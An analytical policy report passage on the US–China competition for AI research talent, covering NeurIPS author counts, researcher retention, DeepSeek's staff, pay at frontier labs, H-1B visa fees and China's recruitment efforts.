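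### Two Japanese programmes

Japan twice tried to catch up with the United States in computing through a state programme. In 1976 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to learn to make very large-scale integrated circuits, chips with far more components than existing ones. The programme lasted four years and cost about 70 billion yen, and the government paid roughly 40 percent. About 100 researchers from the rival firms worked in a joint laboratory on problems common to all five, such as how to print finer circuits and make better silicon. The firms did most of the other work in their own laboratories and then competed to sell the chips.

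By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market for memory chips, and Intel, which had pioneered them, had stopped making them. How much the government's programme contributed to this is debatable, because the companies also invested heavily on their own, had access to cheap capital and sold chips to a large electronics industry at home. But the programme did help suppliers such as Nikon and Canon develop equipment that Japanese chipmakers had previously bought from the United States.

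MITI's Fifth Generation project (1982–1992) was more ambitious. It aimed to build computers that could reason and converse, using logic programming on new machines with many processors working in parallel. The government spent more than 50 billion yen. The researchers built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware no longer offered much advantage, and logic programming did not lead to intelligent machines.

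The project still provoked a strong response in the United States. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative, planning to spend about $1 billion over ten years, and American companies formed a research consortium. A state programme can evidently bring a rival government into a race even if it ends up failing.

MITI's chip programme had a target everyone agreed on, which was a memory chip that held more data and cost less per bit. The firms already made chips, and customers were waiting. In the Fifth Generation project, officials and a small group of researchers had to guess which kind of computer would matter ten years later, and Japan had no rival effort of similar size to show that they had guessed wrong. The IMF's finding that industrial policy does more for products that are already competitive fits both cases.

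If frontier AI mainly requires more compute and steady improvement of known methods, Beijing's task resembles the chip programme. A follower can copy much of what the leader does, in part through distillation, and the state can concentrate on supplying chips and power. If AGI needs a new idea, a centralised Chinese effort would be more like the Fifth Generation project, and the country with more independent laboratories would have the better chance.

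Even the more hopeful comparison, with Japan, has limits for China. Japanese firms could buy American chipmaking equipment while they learned to make their own, but American export controls now keep China from buying the best of it. Japanese firms also had the time they needed, most of a decade after 1976, to take over the memory market, and their American competitors stayed in the same business throughout. A Chinese chip programme on that schedule would not succeed until the mid-2030s.

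## Do the United States and its firms still lead in AI talent?

More of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, if authors at the NeurIPS conference are a fair sample. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang counted these authors for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). The share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

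According to the wargame footnote, U.S. companies have "advantages in talent". That is out of date if it refers to how many top researchers each country has. It is probably still true of the few firms that build frontier models, but the evidence for this is much thinner, and many of the researchers behind the advantage come from China.

### Counting NeurIPS authors

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang followed 10,280 of these authors from first degree to current employer, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The career histories come from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission website, where researchers enter their own details. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools processed the histories and people checked the results.

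In this count and the earlier ones, a researcher's country of origin means the country where they earned their first degree. This is only a rough guide. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who grew up in Sichuan, would count as American because she took her first degree at Princeton.

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, made the two earlier counts from much smaller samples. Its 2019 sample had 675 researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) later updated the information on their careers. OODA Loop reports MacroPolo's 2022 figure for first degrees from American universities. The Economist separately applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors between them, chosen at random from the 2025 conference.

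| Percent of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11 | 27 | 41 | 37 |
| Work in the U.S. | 59 | 46 | 34 | 32 |
| First degree in China | 29 | 46 | 57 | 51 |
| First degree in the U.S. | 20 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37 | 57 | 69 | 68 |

In 2019, more than five times as many of these researchers worked in the United States as in China. The balance has clearly shifted toward China since then, but the size of China's present lead is less certain. Published figures differ even for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China, a gap of 14 points, while the Carnegie Endowment comparison has a gap of 19. The two sources may have treated some groups, such as graduate students, differently.

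The sample of 10,280 is large enough that chance hardly matters, but it leaves out 60 percent of the authors, and people who keep complete career histories on OpenReview may differ from those who don't. The two countries would be level if Americans outnumbered Chinese by a little over four points among the missing authors. China also leads in The Economist's random sample, by five points. But co-authors tend to work in the same country, so a sample of 600 papers gives a less precise estimate than 4,000 unrelated people would. The margin of error on that five-point gap is between three and seven points. Together, the two counts make a modest Chinese lead likely.

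A falling share also doesn't mean that America has fewer top researchers. NeurIPS has grown quickly, with submissions up 38 percent in 2025 alone, according to KrASIA. If the total number of authors grew by more than 36 percent between 2022 and 2025, as it almost certainly did, the number of American authors rose too. That growth makes it harder to call NeurIPS authors elite. There are more than 25,000 of them, and one good paper qualifies all its co-authors, so Ma and Yang overstate how select the group is when they call it the "Navy Seals" of the field.

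The answer may change if the question is about the West as a whole and not just the United States. About 25 percent of the authors in the Carnegie count work outside the United States and China. The West is ahead of China if a little more than a quarter of them work in Europe, Canada or another Western country. Europe alone had 10 percent of the authors in 2019, and Ma and Yang found that it was a slightly more attractive place to work in 2025 than in 2022. So the West probably still has more NeurIPS authors than China. Counting the whole West matters for firms because American companies employ many researchers abroad, notably at Google DeepMind in London.

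Broader headcounts differ because they count different people. Digital Science, a data company, finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The Economist notes that China's total is larger than those of America, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. A separate report, cited in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025), puts China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 top "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, about sixteen times Digital Science's number, and writes that no country has more AI talent. But its data exclude China, so they show only that America leads countries such as India and Germany.

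China's researchers are also younger. Students make up 47 percent of the Chinese researchers Digital Science counts and about 30 percent of those in the West. Without students, China would still lead by a smaller margin, with about 27,000 researchers to about 10,000 in the United States. Many of today's students will soon be experienced researchers.

### Why China's share rose

China gained about equally from training more researchers and from keeping a larger share of them. In 2022, 46 percent of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China, and 57 percent of those people worked there, or 26 percent of all authors. In 2025 the figures were 57 and 69 percent, or 39 percent of all authors. If the share who stayed had not changed, the 2025 total would have been 32 or 33 percent, about halfway between 26 and 39. Ma and Yang attribute the increase in the share who stayed partly to jobs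 in China's AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules.

The same arithmetic shows that China depends little on foreigners. Of all authors, 41 percent work in China, and about 39 percent both work there and took their first degrees there.

American institutions depend heavily on foreign researchers. The Economist found that roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from America. The Chinese-educated share has grown by four percentage points since 2022, according to Ma and Yang. It grew even though more Chinese researchers stayed at home, because America's share of all NeurIPS authors fell by about a quarter, while the share from China working abroad fell only slightly, from about 20 to 18 percent. The second decline was small because China now trains many more researchers.

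In the Carnegie data, Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures cover every move the researchers have made since university, some of them decades ago, rather than one year's migration. About 3,500 people in the sample work in the United States and about 1,340 took their first degrees there, and the difference is close to the reported gain. The same calculation accounts for the Chinese figure.

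The other is a ratio of 30 to 1. As the 2022 version of the figure shows, Ma and Yang divide the number of researchers in the United States with first degrees from China by the number of researchers in China with first degrees from the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) instead presents the ratio as a comparison of journeys in opposite directions, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) treats it as a count of people who moved from America to China. A Chinese scientist who earns a doctorate in California and then goes home is on neither side of the ratio. It is good evidence that few people with American first degrees work in China, but it doesn't show how many Chinese researchers return. The ratio has also fallen from 46 to 1 in three years.

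### Those who came have mostly stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America. Of the 675 researchers in it, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had joined Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of those 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

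Few of the 100 people in the sample moved to China, which is impressive given that Chinese scientists in America faced visa delays, a pandemic and several espionage prosecutions that later collapsed. Because the sample is so small, the true proportion who moved could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent, but even 18 percent would be a small minority.

The Economist's figures on returning researchers look worse for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. Both findings can be true because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already established in America in 2019, while The Economist's 2025 group includes new graduates who went straight home and people who studied in countries other than the United States. Someone settled in a job, perhaps with a family and a green card, is much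 less likely to leave than a new graduate.

The workforce can also shrink while the retention rate stays high, because the rate covers only people who have already come. Suppose 1,000 top researchers from China work in the United States, and 2.3 percent of them leave each year, as do 2.3 percent of any newcomers. At that rate, 87 out of 100 remain after six years.

| New arrivals each year | Still there from the original 1,000 after six years | Total after six years |
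|---|---|---|
| 100 | 870 | 1,437 |
| 20 | 870 | 983 |
| 0 | 870 | 870 |

A study of the original group would show 87 percent retention in every row. With 100 arrivals a year, the total grows by 44 percent in six years and would eventually pass 4,000. Replacing the people who leave takes 23 arrivals a year. With only 20, the total declines, slowly enough at first to be easy to overlook, and the group would also be getting older.

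The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States seems to be falling. Stanford HAI reports that it has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Arrivals still exceed departures, but the margin in 2025 was only 8 percent of its 2022 peak. The data leave out researchers in China, so they can't show how much arrivals from there have fallen. The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China is the better evidence on that point. It rose from 57 to 69 percent, which suggests a smaller fall.

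### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek lists everyone who worked on its papers, so outsiders can study the careers of staff at a Chinese frontier laboratory. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined all 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose institutional affiliations they found, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent were now in China. Eighty had been at an American institution, 13 of them for five years or more, and most of those 13 had returned to China.

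The 53.5 percent figure matters most because it means a Chinese company can build models near the frontier with a staff that mostly never studied or worked abroad. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the DeepSeek model that startled American investors in January 2025, had a foreign degree.

The 70.3 percent figure is much weaker evidence, although Johnston and Zegart present it as a failure of American retention. They started with people who had worked for a company in China, so naturally most live in China. A study of OpenAI's Chinese-born staff would find that nearly all had stayed in America. Measuring what proportion of Chinese researchers go home requires following a group that starts in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

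The data also contain errors. An earlier version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), took career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Roman letters, so a catalogue can easily merge their records. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors as currently at Boston Children's Hospital and at a pharmaceutical company. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although by all other accounts he studied and made his career in China. Mistakes like these give foreign affiliations to people who never had them, so the true share of home-grown staff is probably higher than 53.5 percent, and fewer than 80 researchers may have been to the United States.

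Many of those who did go to the United States stayed only briefly. Of the 49 authors in the 2025 study who had an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year.

### What a list of authors leaves out

NeurIPS papers are a better measure of Chinese research than of American research. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that give away their models have less reason to keep their methods secret. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to KrASIA. The best researchers in America increasingly work at laboratories that publish little. Google lost first place in the Carnegie ranking of institutions to Peking University, perhaps because it lost good researchers or perhaps only because it published less.

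A fairly small number of researchers who did not publish could reverse the national count. China's lead of 6.4 points among 25,677 authors amounts to about 1,640 people. The countries would be level if American laboratories employed 1,640 more researchers of the same standard who did not publish at NeurIPS than Chinese laboratories do. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta together could well account for that many, but nobody outside the companies can check, and some Chinese companies also keep their work private.

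Counting authors also gives everyone on a paper equal weight. Zegart and Johnston report that DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, and 17 worked in business and compliance. (Two held more than one role, and some had no listed role.) The R1 paper distinguishes 18 core contributors from 176 others. Four of those 18 had been the only core contributors to an earlier paper, and they worked on all five papers DeepSeek had published by then. Losing those four would probably hurt the company more than losing all 30 data labellers, but they make up only about 2 percent of either paper's authors.

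Training a frontier model requires engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. This work seldom leads to a conference paper, so a country could have many published AI researchers but few engineers with this experience. Engineers gain it mostly on the job, on very large clusters, and American firms own most of those clusters.

A headcount can miss a lot about AI talent. The most cited research paper of this century, according to *Nature*, describes a way of training very deep neural networks that nearly all generative AI models now use. He Kaiming and three other Chinese researchers wrote it at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing. They didn't present it at NeurIPS, so a count of that conference's authors would have missed it. He Kaiming now teaches at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

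Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, in four years instead of the usual six or so. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him and that Stanford and MIT were open to him. He returned to China instead and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. In July 2026, some rankings placed its Kimi K3 model beside the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yang is one of the 10 returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Another also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed in America started companies. These numbers are too small to prove that the most enterprising people return, but they are a good reason not to take too much comfort from the 87 percent who stayed.

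### Countries and firms

China's lead is mainly in its universities. Peking and Tsinghua now hold the top two places in the Carnegie ranking. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every accepted paper and ranks Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking third. In the count of 52,000 Chinese researchers, Tsinghua has 2,667, compared with 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba.

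Universities build almost none of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. American organisations released 50 notable models and Chinese ones 30. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7, DeepSeek 4 and Moonshot 3. China does better on research papers, with 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Universities still matter to firms because they train their staff, and a company like DeepSeek could hardly have hired so many good people in China ten years ago.

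American firms produce more and better models, but they also have many more chips, so their lead in models doesn't prove that they have better researchers. Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier on far less compute, which could suggest that their researchers are very capable. But these laboratories also learn from American papers and train on American models' outputs, so their results aren't a reliable measure of talent either.

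Nobody has published a comparison of the staff of the leading laboratories in both countries using the same method. The closest is Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study, which compares DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people named in the report on OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's authors averaged 4,403 citations and DeepSeek's just over 1,000, but the medians were much closer, at 338 and 249. The typical authors therefore had similar records, although OpenAI had a small number of very highly cited ones, which fits the idea of an American advantage at the very top. However, citations are a poor measure of ability, particularly for people whose employers discourage publishing. They also rise with fame. Within about a year, the median for DeepSeek's enlarged group had risen to 681, partly because so many researchers cited the company's 2025 work.

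OpenAI is also bigger than DeepSeek. It credited 483 people on GPT-5 alone, including marketing, design and leadership staff, while DeepSeek's seven papers, published over more than two years, have 356 authors in total. OpenAI is also one of several American laboratories at the frontier.

Many of the people in those laboratories come from China, though estimates vary widely. The Economist found that 15 percent of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That figure is probably too low for researchers, since it includes people in marketing and misses anyone born in China who studied only abroad. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, a leaked staff list described half of its researchers as coming from China, but the list covers a small group of star recruits. The Economist also found a figure of 35 percent among NeurIPS authors at American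 institutions, which may be a fair guess for research staff in general. American firms' talent advantage thus depends partly on their ability to attract Chinese researchers, which they could lose even if American universities taught as well as ever.

The quality of researchers affects the odds of the race more than China's lead in numbers does. In the contest example, the American side's chance without state help was 75 percent. If both sides had equally good researchers, it would fall eight points, to 67 percent. If China also had 19 percent more researchers, as in the Carnegie count, the American chance would fall only two more points, to 65 percent, assuming that research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers.

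## What draws researchers to Western firms, and what could drive them away?

American firms can keep their talent advantage only while good researchers, many from China, want to work for them and can get into the country. The firms provide most of what attracts people: pay, compute, colleagues and know-how. The U.S. government decides who may enter, and in 2025 it tried to make entry much more expensive, but the courts stopped it in 2026.

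### Pay and shares

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. OpenAI's total stock-based pay equals 46 percent of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies. The $1.5 million average is a poor guide to a typical researcher's pay because a few very large grants can raise it. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

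Top researchers were well paid even before 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the highest packages at about $500,000 in 2017 and those of top software engineers at more than $700,000 around 2023. In 2025, Meta began offering a few researchers and executives packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases up to $1 billion, according to Newser. Google lost Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and at least two other researchers. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner.

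Much of this money comes with conditions. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's stock grants usually depend on performance and may take longer than the typical four years to vest, so people who leave early may lose shares.

High pay helps the American side in the AI race only when it brings researchers from abroad or stops them from leaving the country. When Meta hires from Google, the number of researchers in the United States stays the same. High pay also depends on private ownership. A public-private partnership could let employees keep their shares, but a nationalised laboratory would have to pay them some other way.

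### Compute, colleagues and know-how

Researchers also want chips, because they test most ideas by training models, and waiting a week for a turn on the cluster slows their work. Mark Zuckerberg advertised Meta's new laboratory in 2025 by promising more compute per researcher than any competitor. Companies don't publish that figure, but Anthropic's compute commitments per employee give a rough idea of the scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Kabir's figures imply about 5,300 employees, which comes to some $150 million each. The commitments cover several years, and much of the compute will serve customers, but no Chinese laboratory can offer anything close. This advantage depends partly on U.S. export controls, which keep the best chips out of China. If Washington lifted them, American firms would lose some of their appeal.

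The United States has attracted the very best AI researchers most strongly. In 2022, 57 percent of the top 2 percent worked there, compared with 42 percent of the top 20 percent, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. Good researchers may want to be near one another, though it is less clear that this makes them more productive. Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) found that American inventors produced more patents after moving to larger clusters. But Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that scientists who stayed in Germany after the Nazis dismissed their Jewish colleagues did not become less productive, even when they lost excellent colleagues in their own department. Those scientists were physicists, chemists and mathematicians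 at universities, who could work alone far more easily than people who share one training run.

Large training runs also require know-how that firms rarely write down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that over 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of suspected or confirmed hardware faults. Engineers who have been through this learn which warnings matter and how to restart without losing much work. A newcomer can learn this from them in months, which is a reason to join a leading firm. Rivals also have a reason to hire these engineers away, because they take the knowledge with them.

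### What researchers say they want

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, both leading conferences. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where researchers would move, ahead of lifestyle and culture, politics, and personal relationships. Just under half said a country's immigration policies mattered to them, and about a quarter called current immigration difficulties a deterrent.

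The answers suggest that good jobs can make up for a lot of visa trouble. But the survey dates from 2019, before the pandemic and before Chinese laboratories neared the frontier, and only about one in six invitees took part. The best professional opportunities have changed since then, especially for people from China. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but researchers can now do so there without moving abroad or working in a second language.

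### Freedom to leave

A researcher in California can quit and immediately join or start a competitor, because state law voids nearly all agreements that forbid it. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and investors have since valued it at $965 billion, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Few other places offer both this legal freedom and so much capital for new companies.

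Foreigners have less of this freedom. Many work on an H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for several years. To change jobs, a worker needs the new employer to file a petition, and one who loses a job usually has 60 days to find another or leave the country. Gulf News reports that the government plans to abolish this grace period, which would make it riskier for a foreign researcher to join a start-up that might fail.

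Western employers outside the United States offer some of the same attractions without requiring an American visa. Google DeepMind in London has Google's money and chips, although it has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Researchers can also leave American employers to start a serious company in Europe, as the founders of the French developer Mistral did after working at Google DeepMind and Meta. Both companies still depend on the United States, since DeepMind has an American owner and both rely on chips designed there.

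### How the attractions reinforce one another

Good researchers produce better models, which bring in customers and investors. Their money pays for the chips and salaries that attract more good researchers. Anthropic has gone through this cycle within five years. It began with a small group from OpenAI and has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

The loop makes both gains and losses bigger than they first appear. Suppose ten good hires bring in enough money and chips to attract five more people, those five attract two or three more, and so on. The firm would eventually gain about twenty people in total, and losing ten would likewise lead to a loss of about twenty. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is in AI.

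A fall in share prices could quickly make Western firms less attractive, because so much of their researchers' pay is in shares. Success might also lead researchers to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock-market listing could let the company's employees sell their equity. People who have made a fortune can afford to retire or start a rival. A government could remove reasons for working at a laboratory by taking its chips or making it do work its researchers object to. A shortage of new researchers would take the longest to do harm, and high retention could hide it for years.

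Most changes in immigration policy would not stop a firm from offering researchers pay, colleagues and know-how, because it can offer them in another country. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already moved to expand in India as American visa rules change. Expanding abroad keeps researchers with a Western firm but outside the United States, where they would be harder for an American national project to use. The U.S. government has much more influence over whether researchers can study at an American university, settle permanently in the country and found a company there.

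### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, for which employers had generally paid between $960 and $7,595. The fee applied mainly to workers still abroad. It did not apply to renewals or, generally, to foreign students already in the country. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the government said that exceptions in the national interest would be "extraordinarily rare".

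Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026 a judge in Boston struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed. The immigration agency then agreed to stop collecting the fee but said it would start again if it won, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay* (2026). A California judge has also thrown out the policies that put the fee into effect, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports. Trump nevertheless extended the order for another year in September. Employers do not have to pay the fee unless a higher court revives it.

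By 15 February 2026 the government had received only 85 payments of the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, according to Fox News' *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K H-1B visa fee*. That count doesn't establish that the fee is prohibitive, even though the programme provides up to 85,000 new visas a year, because companies file most of their new petitions in the spring, after an annual lottery. In the months before February, most of the employers filing were probably universities and hospitals, which don't have to enter the lottery. The count also doesn't show how many employers gave up on a foreign candidate and how many hired a student already in the country instead.

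The leading AI firms could easily afford the fee, which is less than Anthropic spends on one employee in a month. Universities and young companies would find it much harder to pay. Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of Florida each received more than 100 H-1B approvals in fiscal 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive. Since January, public universities in Texas have also needed written permission from a state agency to sponsor H-1B workers.

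A permanent fee might do the firms more damage. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The fee would cover foreign graduates of American universities, whom the 2025 order mostly spared and whom AI companies most often want. Universities wouldn't pay it, because their petitions don't count towards the limit. The government has also changed the H-1B lottery to favour higher-paid workers. This probably helps the frontier laboratories, which few employers can outbid, at the expense of start-ups.

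### Chinese students, investigations and research money

Chinese researchers face visa obstacles in the United States that even a rich employer can't pay to remove. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions it links to China's military. Others have waited months to renew their visas without knowing whether they could finish their degrees. Visa policy has also been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", and three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. No general ban had followed by the end of that year. More Chinese-educated researchers now work in China than before, but nobody has separated the effect of American visa rules from that of better jobs at home.

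The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted scientists for spying or hiding ties to China, and many of the cases failed. In a 2021 survey of almost 2,000 scientists at American universities, 42 percent of those who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9 percent of the others. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed that survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

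Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, and few of the Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left. Neither survey was confined to AI. The investigations may have done more to deter people who had not yet come, and a survey of scientists in America doesn't include them.

Cuts to research budgets would take even longer to affect the firms, because they would act through the universities that train future staff. The White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, by more than half for 2026. Congress cut it by only about 3 percent. ITIF instead proposes five-year grants for leading AI academics and a special visa category for foreign AI researchers, but admits that both ideas go against current policy.

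### The case for restrictions

Some employees do leak secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied confidential files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. Supporters of restrictions can argue that one such employee may give away more than many honest ones contribute.

Whether excluding researchers would help the American side depends on how much leaks through them. In the version of the contest example where a fifth of American effort leaks, the American side has a 65 percent chance of winning. Suppose Washington excluded everyone with a first degree from China, about 35 percent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions, and that output again rises with the square root of the number of researchers. The American chance would rise to 71 percent if this stopped every leak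 and fall to 62 percent if it stopped none. To keep the chance at 65 percent, the exclusion would have to prevent about 40 percent of the leakage, or about 70 percent if everyone excluded went to work in China.

A $100,000 visa fee has no security benefit to offset its drawbacks, because it does not distinguish between an honest applicant and a thief. Hacking, published papers and distillation would also continue to spread AI knowledge as before.

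ITIF calls fears of theft legitimate but argues for better security instead of alienating foreign researchers. Limits on who can copy model weights, and records of who has opened which files, would apply to all employees and drive few away. Intrusive checks aimed at Chinese staff would drive away more. Some Chinese researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

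## What would the Chinese state and Chinese firms need to overcome in talent?

China trains more AI researchers than any other country and keeps most of them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that some of those who build its frontier models have never trained, worked or published abroad. But Chinese laboratories are short of certain people, especially engineers who have managed the largest training runs, and lack some of what would attract them. The government can offer money, visas and posts, or stop people from leaving, while firms can offer pay and a chance to lead. Copying American models also lets Chinese laboratories manage without some of the people they cannot hire.

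### Few foreign recruits

For every NeurIPS author with an American first degree who worked in China in 2025, 30 with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An October 2026 New York Times article, reprinted by The Straits Times, described this as one researcher making the opposite journey for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, but the ratio doesn't count journeys.

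If about 35 percent of the American-based authors had Chinese first degrees, as The Economist found in its own sample, the 30-to-1 ratio means that about 1,200 authors with Chinese first degrees worked in America and about 40 with American first degrees worked in China. Some of those 40 are probably Chinese citizens who went to America for college and then returned, so the number of Americans would be even smaller. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so chance might explain the fall in the ratio from 46 to 30.

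The ratio also exaggerates how much more attractive the United States is, because more than four times as many authors have Chinese first degrees as American ones. Even after adjusting for this, authors with Chinese first degrees were about seven times as likely to work in the United States as authors with American first degrees were to work in China.

Over the past two years, the Chinese government has tried to recruit more foreigners by introducing a visa for scientists and offering what The Straits Times calls lucrative research grants. The K visa, which began in October 2025, lets young foreigners with science or technology degrees come without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Carnegie figures cannot show whether it works, because they cover papers submitted in May 2025, before the visa began. IANS reports that recent U.S. visa restrictions and cuts in research funding may not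 show in the data yet either.

China attracts some eminent foreigners. Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2025, has joined Tsinghua University to lead a new research centre that uses AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). But a chemist who uses AI is of little help in training a frontier model.

An easier visa deals with only part of the problem. Foreigners must also weigh working in Chinese, living with internet censorship and having almost no chance of becoming citizens. The government could change the censorship and citizenship rules, but the language barrier would remain. Firms can avoid these obstacles by hiring people abroad, as ByteDance does in Singapore and California, but after the Manus case they may hesitate to put an important research team overseas.

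China probably loses little by having few foreign researchers. If foreigners added 10 percent to the Chinese side's research staff, the American side's chance of winning in the contest example would fall only from 75 to 74 percent, assuming output rises with the square root of the number of researchers. A few people with rare experience would add more than this estimate, which is based on average researchers.

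### Researchers who have settled abroad

Chinese researchers who already live in America are a better source of experience, but most of them don't want to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang write that around 90 percent of those who came for doctorates have historically stayed long term, and 87 of the 100 researchers they followed fit that pattern.

The Chinese government has long tried to bring such people home. In 2008 it began the Thousand Talents programme, which offered overseas scientists money and well-funded posts. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023) that recruits to the branch for younger scientists were good researchers but, as a group, not among the very best before they returned. Afterwards they published more, mainly as last author, the usual place for the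 head of a laboratory. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to bigger budgets and larger teams. The programme also made American investigators suspicious of scientists who accepted Chinese funding, which probably made some scientists more cautious about taking part.

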